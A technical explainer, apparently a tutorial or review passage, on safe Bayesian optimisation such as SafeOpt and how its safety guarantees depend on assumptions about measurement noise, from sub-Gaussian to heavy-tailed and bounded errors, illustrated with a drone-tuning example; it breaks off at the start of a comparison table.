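# Safe exploration when measurement noise is heavy-tailed, bounded or adversarial

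## What does safe exploration assume about measurement noise?

Safe exploration means learning by experiment how an unknown system behaves without any experiment crossing a safety limit. It arises wherever a bad trial does harm. An engineer tuning a flying robot can crash it, and a physician testing electrical stimulation on a patient with a spinal cord injury can cause pain. Safe exploration algorithms start with a few settings known to be safe, measure the system there, use the measurements to certify nearby settings as safe, and gradually move outward. Unlike careful trial and error, they carry a mathematical guarantee that, with a probability the user sets in advance, every setting they try over the whole run is safe.

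The safety guarantee holds only for certain kinds of measurement error. Most proofs require sub-Gaussian noise, which means roughly that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, list network delays and readings from radar or lidar sensors as cases that violate this requirement. How much of the guarantee still holds in such cases depends on where the proof uses the noise assumption.

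### The safety function and its estimate

A drone serves as the example throughout. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone whose task was to shift its position by one metre during a five-second test flight. They required the drone's peak angular speed to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second, because fast rotation is a sign of the oscillations that precede a crash. In a simplified version with a single tuning parameter $x$, the controller's time constant in seconds, small values of $x$ make the drone react aggressively and large values make it sluggish. The safety function is

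$$f(x) = 0.5 - (\text{peak angular speed with setting } x),$$

and a setting is safe when $f(x) \ge 0$. Nobody knows $f$ beforehand. Flight number $t$ with setting $x_t$ yields a reading $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The error need not be small: Berkenkamp and colleagues set its standard deviation to 0.1 radians per second for this constraint, while the safety margin itself was typically below 0.1.

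We can infer $f$ at other settings from a few readings only if $f$ is smooth. A kernel $k(x,x')$ expresses this smoothness. It is large when two settings are close and falls off with distance, for example $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/\ell^2)$ with a length scale $\ell$. Weighted sums $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k(x, x_j)$ and their limits form a space of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, which grows as $f$ gets larger or more jagged. The proofs assume a known bound $B$ on the RKHS norm, so that $\|f\| \le B$. This limits how fast $f$ can change between settings, and the standard analysis expresses the limit as a Lipschitz constant $L$, with $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L|x-x'|$.

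The estimate of $f$ comes from a Gaussian process, a model that treats the values of $f$ at any finite number of settings as jointly normal, with covariances that the kernel supplies. Let $K_t$ be the $t \times t$ matrix of kernel values between the settings flown so far, $k_t(x)$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and those settings, $y_{1:t}$ the vector of readings, and $\rho^2$ the noise variance in the model. The posterior mean and the square of the posterior standard deviation are

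$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \rho^2 I)^{-1} y_{1:t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \rho^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The first is the best guess at $f(x)$, and the second measures how uncertain that guess is. The second formula does not contain the readings $y$, so once the settings are given, $\sigma_t(x)$ is the same however large the errors were.

### One round of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds, and tested it on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats under spinal stimulation. SafeOpt works on a finite grid of settings and starts from a given safe set $S_0$. In the original version, the quantity being maximised also had to stay above a safety threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the objective from the safety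 constraint and allowed several safety functions, so that a drone can track its path as closely as possible while keeping its angular speed within a separate limit.

At the start of round $t$ it computes a confidence interval at every grid point,

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ is the confidence multiplier. (Both papers write $\beta_t$ for the square of this number.) It then intersects the interval with those of all earlier rounds, so that intervals can only tighten. Write $l_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ for the lower and upper ends of the result.

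The lower ends of the intervals enlarge the safe set. If $f$ is at least $l_t(x)$ at a certified point $x$ and cannot change faster than $L$, then it is non-negative at every $x'$ with $l_t(x) - L|x-x'| \ge 0$, and all those points join the set $S_t$. Suppose the interval at a time constant of 0.9 seconds runs from 0.05 to 0.09 radians per second, and $L$ is 0.5. The lower end certifies every time constant within 0.1 seconds of 0.9, so the drone may now fly with a time constant of 0.8 seconds.

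If $f(0.9)$ were at the upper end of its interval, 0.09, settings down to 0.72 would qualify as safe, and some of these are still outside $S_t$. This makes 0.9 an expander, a safe point whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt also keeps a list of potential maximisers, the safe points that could still turn out to perform best. It tests the point with the widest interval on either list in the next flight, then repeats the process with the new reading.

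Some safe settings stay out of reach however long this goes on. If the algorithm can learn $f$ only to accuracy $\epsilon$, one step of certification from a set $S$ leads at most to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : \text{some } x' \in S \text{ has } f(x') - \epsilon - L|x-x'| \ge 0\}.$$

Repeating the step until nothing changes gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. This set excludes good settings that lie beyond a band of dangerous ones, and SafeOpt is not compared with explorers that would cross the band.

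### The theorem

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the functions have RKHS norm at most $B$, that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$, and that the starting set is non-empty and truly safe. Each flight returns $q+1$ readings, one for performance and one for each of $q$ safety functions. They set

$$\beta_t = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_{(t-1)(q+1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\gamma_n$ is the information capacity, the largest amount of information that $n$ readings can carry about the unknown function under the Gaussian-process model. For many common kernels $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The theorem then has two conclusions, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every flight of the run satisfies every safety constraint. And from round $t^*$ onward, the setting with the best certified performance is within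 $\epsilon$ of the best in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, where $t^*$ is the smallest positive integer with

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\, \gamma_{(q+1)t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+R^{-2})}.$$

The condition on the number of rounds comes from bounding how long the safe set can stay unchanged and how many times it can grow. While the set is unchanged, the widest confidence interval among expanders and maximisers shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{C_1 \beta_n^2 \gamma_{(q+1)n}/(n-n_0)}$, where $n_0$ is the round in which this period began. Once that width falls to $\epsilon$, either a new point can be added or the algorithm has already certified everything it can. In the worst case the set grows by one grid point at a time, so the condition includes the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$, which is one more than the number of grid points reachable with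 perfect knowledge of $f$.

The safety guarantee holds from the first flight, not just after $t^*$, and its proof requires only that the confidence intervals contain the true functions. If the multiplier that sets their width is too small for the actual noise, the guarantee may not hold. If it is larger than necessary, exploration takes more rounds.

### What the original paper assumed

Later descriptions of SafeOpt differ from the original on what it assumes about noise. Tokmak and colleagues write that Sui and colleagues require independent, identically distributed Gaussian errors. Sui and colleagues do start with that assumption, but they say in the same passage that they will relax it. Their confidence lemma, and therefore their safety theorem, instead requires errors that have mean zero given the history and never exceed a known size.

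The lemma does not require the errors to be independent or Gaussian, and their spread can differ from one setting to another, provided that a single bound limits the size of them all. Gaussian noise has no such bound, so the lemma does not strictly relax the Gaussian assumption, and the theorem does not strictly cover the noise in the paper's own problem statement. The sub-Gaussian condition of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers both bounded and Gaussian noise.

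The two papers also differ in how wide they make the confidence intervals. Sui and colleagues use the multiplier $\beta_t$ given by $\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ is here a bound on the squared norm. At a failure probability of 5%, the second term alone makes the multiplier about $90\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ in the first round.

### Where the noise enters the proof

A short calculation isolates the role of the errors. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of readings, $\mu_t(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\, y_i$, with the noise weights $h_t(x) = (K_t + \rho^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$. Substituting $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ gives

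$$f(x) - \mu_t(x) = \Big[f(x) - \sum_i h_i(x) f(x_i)\Big] - \sum_i h_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The bracket is the error that the estimate would have with perfect readings. In an RKHS the value $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f$ with the kernel bump at $x$, so the bracket equals the inner product of $f$ with $k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i h_i(x) k(\cdot,x_i)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $B$ times the norm of that difference. The squared norm expands to

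$$k(x,x) - 2k_t(x)^\top h_t(x) + h_t(x)^\top K_t h_t(x).$$

Since $K_t h_t(x) = k_t(x) - \rho^2 h_t(x)$, this simplifies to $\sigma_t^2(x) - \rho^2\|h_t(x)\|^2$. The outcome is the bound that Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, take as their starting point:

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le B\,\tilde\sigma_t(x) + \Big|\sum_i h_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i\Big|, \qquad \tilde\sigma_t(x) = \sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x) - \rho^2\|h_t(x)\|^2}.$$

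The first term, the unexplored part, involves no probability and holds for any settings and any errors, including adversarial ones. Every assumption about noise therefore serves to control the second term, the weighted sum of past errors.

Suppose $k(x,x)=1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the drone has flown once. At the setting it flew, the unexplored part is at most about $0.01B$, and the measurement error has a weight of 0.99. Far from that setting, the weight is near zero and the unexplored part is near $B$. After ten flights at the same setting, each error has a weight of about 0.1, so a single error of 3 radians per second moves the estimate by about 0.3, several times the margin the drone has to spare.

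### Classes of noise

The literature classifies measurement errors by how fast their probability must fall as they get larger. The table lists five classes of mean-zero errors. The third column gives each class's upper bound on the probability that an error exceeds $c$ in absolute value. The last column evaluates that bound at $c = 20$, with every scale parameter equal to 1 and, in the bottom row, $a = 0.5$.

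| Noise class | Condition | Limit on the probability of an error above $c$ | At $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | $\lvert\varepsilon\rvert \le m$ always | zero for $c \ge m$ | 0 |
| Sub-Gaussian | $E[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}] \le e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for all $\lambda$ | $2e^{-c^2/(2R^2)}$ | below $10^{-86}$ |
| Sub-exponential | $E[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}] \le e^{\lambda^2\nu^2/2}$ for $\lvert\lambda\rvert < 1/\alpha$ | $2e^{-c/(2\alpha)}$ for $c \ge \nu^2/\alpha$ | 0.009% |
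| Finite variance | $E[\varepsilon^2] \le s^2$ | $s^2/c^2$ | 0.25% |
| Finite moment of order $1+a$ | $E[\lvert\varepsilon\rvert^{1+a}] \le v$, with $0 < a \le 1$ | $v/c^{1+a}$ | 1.1% |

Teutsch and colleagues give examples for several rows. Thermal noise in a resistor is Gaussian, and some errors in wind-power forecasts follow sub-exponential distributions. Economists model company sizes with log-normal distributions, which have finite variance but heavier tails than the rows above allow. In the last row, values of $a$ below 1 allow noise with infinite variance.

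Each class contains the one above it. Noise that never exceeds $m$ is sub-Gaussian with $R = m$, sub-Gaussian noise is sub-exponential, sub-exponential noise has finite variance, and finite variance implies a finite moment of every lower order. A bound proved for one row also covers all rows above it, though usually with wider intervals.

The nesting of these noise assumptions holds only if the noise has zero mean. A sensor that always reads 0.05 too high has bounded errors, but they are not zero-mean sub-Gaussian for any $R$, and repeated flights would only tighten the interval around the wrong value. Teutsch and colleagues state the nesting for noise with a known mean, which can be subtracted. Results for heavy-tailed noise are also not always directly comparable, because some theorems, including one of theirs, bound the moment of the readings $y$ instead of the errors. A user who knows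 only the noise must then also bound the size of $f$.

### Points chosen from past readings

When the weights are fixed in advance and the errors are independent, standard results turn the conditions in the table into limits on the size of the weighted sum of errors. In SafeOpt, the weights depend on the errors. A reading that is too high by chance raises the lower ends of the intervals, which enlarges the safe set and changes where the drone flies next, and the settings of later flights alter the weights on earlier errors.

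Choosing when to stop measuring based on the results can bias the average, even if each error has mean zero given everything before it. Suppose each error is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an engineer measures a setting once, stops if the error is positive, and otherwise measures once more and averages the two results. The average error is then $+1$ with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and $-1$ with probability 1/4, so its mean is $+0.25$. In safe exploration, overestimates are dangerous because they can make an unsafe setting look safe.

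Proofs that allow such adaptive sampling change both the assumption and the argument. The assumption becomes conditional on the past: given the history up to flight $t$, the next error must satisfy $E[e^{\lambda\varepsilon_t} \mid \text{history}] \le e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. The argument then replaces the weighted sum by a product,

$$\Big|\sum_i h_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i\Big| \le \frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon^\top K_t(K_t+\rho^2 I)^{-1}\varepsilon}.$$

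The square root is a rescaled length of the running sum $\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, k(\cdot,x_i)$. Each term pairs an error with a setting that the algorithm picked before the error occurred, so later choices cannot change the error's weight. Under the conditional assumption, suitably discounted exponentials of such sums never grow in expectation, and a classical inequality then limits the probability that they ever become large. Chowdhury and Gopalan derived their 2017 interval this way, and Berkenkamp and colleagues built their multiplier on that interval. Heavy tails can make $E[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}]$ infinite, and the argument then fails.

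Teutsch and colleagues bound the weighted sum directly instead of using the product, which gives narrower intervals in most of their comparisons. But they treat the measured settings as fixed, even in their extension to conditionally sub-Gaussian errors, so their bounds apply to flights planned beforehand. They name safe Bayesian optimisation, the family that includes SafeOpt, as a use for such bounds, but this would need a further argument for settings that depend on earlier errors.

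### One bound for all points and all rounds

The safety proof needs a uniform confidence bound, meaning that with probability $1-\delta$ the intervals at all settings and all rounds contain $f$ at once. Under a weaker guarantee, each interval separately contains $f(x)$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 grid points, 30 rounds and a failure probability of 0.1% per interval, the weaker guarantee permits an average of 30 misses per run. SafeOpt also favours settings where the interval errs upward, because it certifies settings whose intervals have high lower ends. Since it intersects intervals across rounds and never removes a point from the safe set, a miss in one round stays in the certificate for the rest of the run.

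The product bound above already holds for all settings at once, because its square root does not depend on $x$. The direct bound needs a union bound, which divides the permitted failure probability among all the events that could go wrong. Teutsch and colleagues give round $t$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, because these shares add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds, and they split each share again over a grid of settings. The smoothness of the kernel extends the bound to settings between grid points.

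Dividing the failure probability among many intervals widens each one by an amount that depends on the noise class. For a single interval with fixed settings and a failure probability of 5%, sub-Gaussian errors require a factor of $\sqrt{2\ln(2/0.05)} \approx 2.7$ in front of $R\|h_t(x)\|$. Splitting the 5% evenly over 30,000 intervals raises the factor to about 5.3. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.05} \approx 4.5$ for one interval and about 775 for 30,000.

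Experiments often use a fixed multiplier for the confidence intervals instead of dividing the allowed failure probability. In their first drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2 because the value from their lemma can be too conservative to use. They also certified settings from the confidence intervals alone, without a Lipschitz constant. They prove that dropping the constant preserves safety as long as the multiplier follows the lemma, but they say a fixed multiplier roughly limits the failure probability per round, not over the whole run. The theorem therefore did not cover the experiment's 30 flights. None of them was unsafe, which is good evidence for the method on that drone.

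## How do heavier tails break a safety guarantee, and would the data show it?

The drone experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues had thirty safe flights, which is good evidence about the errors that are common enough to appear in thirty flights. A safety theorem must also cover errors that occur once in a thousand flights, and the frequency of these rare errors depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its standard deviation.

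Take two sensors whose errors have mean zero and the same standard deviation. Sensor A has normal errors. The errors of sensor B follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with finite variance and much heavier tails, which Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, also use as a test case. For sensor B, the probability of an error beyond $x$ standard deviations is

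$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{x}{1+x^2} + \arctan x\right),$$

which is close to $0.42/x^3$ for large $x$.

| Error larger than | Sensor A (normal) | Sensor B (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 18% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 5 standard deviations | 6 in 10 million | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10 standard deviations | below $10^{-22}$ | 4 in 10,000 |

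Sensor B looks like the better instrument up to two standard deviations, but it makes errors larger than five standard deviations several thousand times as often as sensor A. Over 30 flights, the chance of at least one error that large is about 9% with sensor B and less than 2 in 100,000 with sensor A.

### From one error to an unsafe flight

Suppose the drone's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 radians per second, less than the 0.1 the model assumes. The true safety value at a time constant of 0.9 seconds is 0.05. The drone has flown with this setting twice. The first reading was exact, and the second was five standard deviations too high, at 0.45, as though the drone had hardly rotated.

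With $k(x,x)=1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the noise in each reading gets a weight of about 0.5 in the estimate, which rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The error does not widen the interval. With a multiplier of 2, the interval extends 0.14 to either side, so its lower end is 0.11, more than twice the true value. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, SafeOpt then certifies every time constant down to 0.69. If $f$ does fall at that rate, it reaches zero at 0.8, and all settings between 0.69 and 0.8 are unsafe. If the second reading had been exact, the lower end would have been $-0.09$ and SafeOpt would have certified nothing new.

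After eight more flights at 0.9 with no measurement error, a newly computed interval runs from 0.03 to 0.15 and contains the true value again. But SafeOpt keeps the earlier lower end of 0.11, so the unsafe settings stay in the safe set. The drone may already have flown one of them by then.

Widening the interval helps much less with sensor B than with sensor A. After $n$ flights at one setting, a single error pushes the interval off the true value if it exceeds roughly $\beta\rho\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the multiplier $\beta$ doubles this threshold. Raising the threshold from five to ten standard deviations makes such an error more than $10^{16}$ times less likely for sensor A, but only about 8 times less likely for sensor B.

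### Why ordinary optimization can absorb such errors

The same mistake does little harm to an optimizer without safety constraints, such as the standard algorithm GP-UCB, which always tries the point whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. If one reading makes a mediocre point look excellent, GP-UCB returns to it, collects ordinary readings and usually stops choosing it. Researchers judge such algorithms by regret, the total shortfall in performance compared with choosing the best point every time, and a few wasted rounds add little to that total. But a safety guarantee covers every trial, and one flight at a setting falsely certified as safe can destroy the drone. A reading that is too low matters much less, since it only delays the growth of the safe set.

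Even ordinary optimization can fail when the noise is far larger than the intervals allow for. Chowdhury and Gopalan showed this with a function scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The error was $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability at one randomly chosen point, and readings everywhere else were exact. After they ran GP-UCB for 10,000 rounds with the multiplier $\ln t$, the posterior mean was a poor estimate of the function. They also ran a variant that set a reading in round $t$ to zero if its absolute value exceeded $t^{1/4}$. Its estimate was almost accurate, and its interval contained the function at every point. They averaged these results over 50 draws of the noise.

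The formulas explain the size of the failure. The experiment used $\rho = 1$, so after $n$ visits to the noisy point, and ignoring its neighbours, the estimate there has a typical error of $10\sqrt{n}/(n+1)$, while the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. Both shrink at about the same rate, so the typical error stays between 7 and 10 posterior standard deviations however often the algorithm returns. The multiplier $\ln t$ is only 2.3 in round 10 and reaches 9.2 in the last round.

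This experiment is weaker evidence about heavy tails than it first appears. Its errors of $\pm 10$ are bounded, so they are sub-Gaussian with $R=10$, and the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues would have prescribed a multiplier above 80 at a failure probability of 5%. The failure came from using a multiplier too small for the noise. For truly heavy-tailed noise, $R$ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite multiplier, which is why Chowdhury and Gopalan left GP-UCB out of their heavy-tailed benchmarks. The setup also suited truncation, the remedy they analyse in the same paper, because every reading at the noisy point had an absolute value of at least 9 and the truncation rule discarded all of them for at least the first 6,500 rounds.

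### What the readings can show

Long records of readings sometimes reveal heavy tails, and an engineer who spots them in time could switch methods. Chowdhury and Gopalan ran statistical tests on three years of prices for 29 stocks and on readings from 41 light sensors. In both cases the tests rejected the normal distribution in favour of a heavy-tailed one.

Short records rarely reveal heavy tails. With sensor B, about 66% of runs of 30 measurements contain no error larger than three standard deviations, so nothing in them would look alarming.

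With rarer errors, even a long record can look perfect. Suppose that at some setting a reading is 0.4 with probability 0.999 and $-499.6$ with probability 0.001. The mean, which is the value of the safety function there, is

$$0.999 \times 0.4 - 0.001 \times 499.6 = -0.1,$$

so the setting is unsafe. Yet 100 readings all show 0.4 with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. The estimate is then 0.40, and with $\rho = 0.1$ and a multiplier of 2 its interval extends only 0.02 to either side. To have a 95% chance of seeing the outlier even once, the engineer would need about 3,000 readings. In the runs where it does appear once among 100 readings, the average drops to $-4.6$, and the setting looks far worse than it is.

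The assumption of zero-mean noise identifies $f$ with the mean of the readings, although a sensor that behaves this way may well be faulty and the true value 0.4. Under this assumption, 100 readings of 0.4 fit a safe setting with a perfect sensor and an unsafe setting with a rare large error equally well, and no method of analysis can separate them. A rule that certifies the setting with probability $q$ after 100 readings of 0.4 certifies the unsafe setting with probability at least $0.90\,q$. To keep the risk of a false certificate below 5%, $q$ has to be below about 5.5%, so the rule must almost always refuse to certify a safe setting.

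### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that the example is an instance of a general rule. They consider any family of probability distributions with three properties:

- every distribution in the family has a finite mean;
- every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family;
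- a mixture of two distributions in the family also belongs to it.

The distributions with finite variance form such a family. The theorem applies to any bounded quantity computed from the readings, such as one that equals 1 if a rule certifies the setting and 0 if it does not. It states that the quantity's largest expected value over all distributions in the family with mean $m$ is the same for every $m$, and so is its smallest. A rule that certifies unsafe settings with probability at most 5%, whatever the distribution, therefore also certifies safe settings with probability at most 5%.

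The proof generalises the sensor calculation. It starts from a distribution with a safe mean, under which the rule certifies with probability $q$. It then replaces this distribution with a mixture that, with probability $1/j$, draws the reading from a second distribution with a mean low enough to make the overall mean unsafe. All $n$ readings come from the original distribution with probability $(1-1/j)^n$, so the rule certifies the unsafe mixture with probability at least $(1-1/j)^n q$, which approaches $q$ as $j$ grows. The sensor is the case $j = 1000$ and $n = 100$.

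Collecting more data when in doubt does not solve the problem. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows this for an experimenter who decides after each reading whether to take another. The notes also cover one-sided intervals, which safe exploration uses. If the lower end of an interval is finite with probability one under even one distribution in the family, then the interval's worst-case probability of containing the mean is zero.

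It is also not enough to assume that the tails are light without specifying how light. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the result holds even for the family of distributions whose moments are all finite. They also show why the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fails. If all readings are equal, all resamples are too, so the interval has zero width.

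### Supplying a moment bound

The theorem does not apply when a moment has a known numerical bound. For example, the distributions with variance at most $s^2$, for a fixed $s$, are not a family of the required kind, because mixing in a distant outlier can push the variance above $s^2$.

The bound limits how large an outlier of a given probability can be. Suppose an outlier has probability $p$ and lies a distance $D$ from the usual reading. It shifts the mean by $pD$ and adds $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance. If the variance is at most $s^2$, the shift is at most $s\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The outlier in the example shifts the mean by 0.5 with $p = 0.001$, which requires a standard deviation of at least 15.8. If an engineer can guarantee that the standard deviation is at most 0.1, an outlier this rare can shift the mean by at most about 0.003.

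A weaker moment bound allows a larger hidden shift. If the moment of order $1+a$ of the distance from the usual reading is at most $v$, and the rare readings have probability $p$, the shift can be as large as $v^{1/(1+a)}\,p^{a/(1+a)}$. For $v = 1$ and $p = 0.001$, this is about 0.03 when $a = 1$ and 0.1 when $a = 0.5$. As $a$ approaches zero, the largest possible shift approaches $v$, however small $p$ is.

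The bound cannot come from the readings alone. Chen notes that the argument extends to the variance, so for any upper limit computed from the data, some distribution in the family makes the true variance almost certain to exceed that limit. Chowdhury and Gopalan nevertheless set the moment bound to the average of the squared readings in their experiments on stock prices and light sensors. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where a mistake adds regret, but a safety certificate based on such an estimate is not guaranteed to hold.

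Knowledge of the instrument can supply the bound. A gyroscope that saturates at 35 radians per second cannot produce an outlier of $-499.6$. Calibration data become useful when combined with such a limit. If 10,500 readings on a test bench contain no outlier, outliers have a probability of at most about 3 in 10,500, at 95% confidence, and can shift the mean by at most about 0.01. This still assumes that errors in flight follow the same distribution as errors on the bench.

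### Learning without a moment bound

Researchers have worked out how much performance is lost when the tails are unknown in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which has no kernel or safety limit. A learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward, and tries to keep regret low over $T$ rounds. Heavy-tailed versions assume that a moment of order $1+a$ of the rewards is at most $u$.

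*(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner who does not know $u$ or does not know $a$ cannot in general match the worst-case regret of one who knows both. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) determines how much worse the learner must do. The table gives the exponent of $T$ in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

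| The learner knows | Finite variance ($a=1$) | $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $u$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $a$ only | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| neither | 2/3 | 7/9 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a power of 1/2 gives 100 and a power of 2/3 gives about 460, before constants. Regret grows faster without a moment bound because the learner must keep trying arms that have given low rewards so far, since they may still have a rare, very large reward. The last row comes from a single algorithm that tries all arms on a schedule fixed in advance and then commits to one. Its regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every fixed $a$ above zero, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly over all $a$ between 0 and 1.

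These results do not contradict Bahadur and Savage, because the regret guarantee is proportional to $u^{1/(1+a)}$, which allows more regret when $u$ is larger, and the algorithm never has to produce a valid confidence interval. They do not carry over to safety, because a safety constraint has a fixed threshold. Whatever the value of $u$, the algorithm must be right about the sign of $f$ at a setting before the first trial there.

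Extra assumptions about the rewards can remove the price. Genalti and colleagues recover nearly the known-parameter regret, with an algorithm that takes neither $a$ nor $u$ as input, if the best arm satisfies

$$E\big[X\,\mathbf{1}\{|X| > M\}\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } M \ge 0.$$

This condition requires rewards of large absolute value to be negative on balance. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, propose a different condition, which neither implies the first nor follows from it. For a set of rewards with total probability $p$, let $b$ be the amount by which the set raises the mean, and let $v$ be the variance of the remaining rewards, multiplied by $1-p$. They call the distribution visible if $b \le \kappa\sqrt{p\,v}$ for every set with $p$ up to some limit $q$. After about $1/p$ readings, the learner has typically seen no rewards from the set, and the average of its readings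 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p\,v}$. Visibility therefore limits $b$ to $\kappa$ standard errors, which a wider interval can cover.

Both conditions protect against hidden gains, because a bandit learner loses most by giving up on a good arm. They offer no protection against hidden losses, which are the danger in safe exploration. The sensor that reads 0.4 or $-499.6$ satisfies both conditions. Do and Nguyen construct an arm whose mean is slightly below zero but which gives a positive reward nine times out of ten. For a mean of $-0.02$, the usual reward is about 0.52, and a sample does not reveal the true mean until it includes losses with a probability of about 1 in 800,000. In a bandit problem, each draw from this arm loses 0.02 on average. If the rewards were readings of a safety function, each draw would be a trial at an unsafe setting.

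The visibility condition could be reversed to limit hidden losses. It would then exclude the faulty sensor for every $\kappa$, because the sensor's usual readings have no variance. But the reversed condition would have to hold at every setting the algorithm might certify, whereas Do and Nguyen need theirs only for the best arm. Someone would also have to vouch for $\kappa$ and $q$ instead of the moment bound. Do and Nguyen prove that no strategy achieves logarithmic regret on all visible distributions unless it is given these constants.

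Symmetric noise is the most promising special case. Do and Nguyen show that every distribution that is symmetric about a finite mean is visible with the same known constants, however heavy its tails. Symmetry helps safety more directly because it makes the mean equal to the median, which can be estimated from repeated readings at one setting without any moment bound. However, the readings cannot confirm that the noise is symmetric, because it could include a rare outlier on one side that has not yet appeared.

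The small sample is another obstacle, since the drone made only 30 flights. For a run of 30 rounds, with the constants for symmetric rewards, Do and Nguyen's algorithm needs 111 readings of each arm to locate its centre and another 656 before it starts to choose. These constants come from the proof, and smaller ones might work in practice.

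## What can be guaranteed when the noise is bounded?

A known limit $m$ on the size of every error rules out distant outliers, so it is a stronger assumption than any moment bound. Engineers often have such a limit. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, point out that most systems filter their measurements to reject outliers, and that a machine can move only a limited distance in one time step. If the errors also average to zero, they cancel over repeated readings and the confidence intervals keep shrinking. If they may contain a bias, the guarantee can still hold, even with certainty, but more data cannot improve its precision beyond some point.

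### Errors that average to zero

Independent errors with mean zero and size at most $m$ are sub-Gaussian with $R = m$, so the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues already covers them. For settings chosen in advance, Teutsch and colleagues offer two more specific intervals. Both start from the unexplored part $B\tilde\sigma_t(x)$ and add a limit on the weighted sum of errors, for which the user may take the smaller of

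$$c_t\, m\, \|h_t(x)\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_t\, s\, \|h_t(x)\|_2 + \tfrac13 c_t^2\, m \max_i |h_i(x)|,$$

where $c_t = \sqrt{2\ln(4Z_t/\delta_t)}$. Here $s$ is a bound on the standard deviation, $Z_t$ is the number of grid points that cover the range of settings, and $\delta_t$ is round $t$'s share of the failure probability, as in the first section. Both limits also need a small correction for settings between grid points.

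The first limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is wide enough for errors that are often as large as $m$. The second comes from Bernstein's inequality and is tighter when most errors are much smaller than $m$, because its main term contains $s$ instead of $m$. Its other term accounts for occasional large errors and depends on the largest weight of any single reading.

Neither limit covers settings that depend on earlier readings, as they do in SafeOpt. For those, an engineer can use the product bound from the first section. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that follows from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. With $R = m$, it limits the weighted sum of errors to

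$$m\,\frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\rho}\sqrt{\ln\det(I + K_t/\rho^2) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

An engineer can compute everything in this formula from the settings flown so far.

The table compares these limits for a drone that has made all its flights at one setting, with $m = 0.1$, $s = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.1$, a failure probability of 5% and 1,000 grid points. It leaves out the correction between grid points. The last column shows how far errors of size $m$ can shift the estimate if they all have the same sign.

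| Readings | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Product bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
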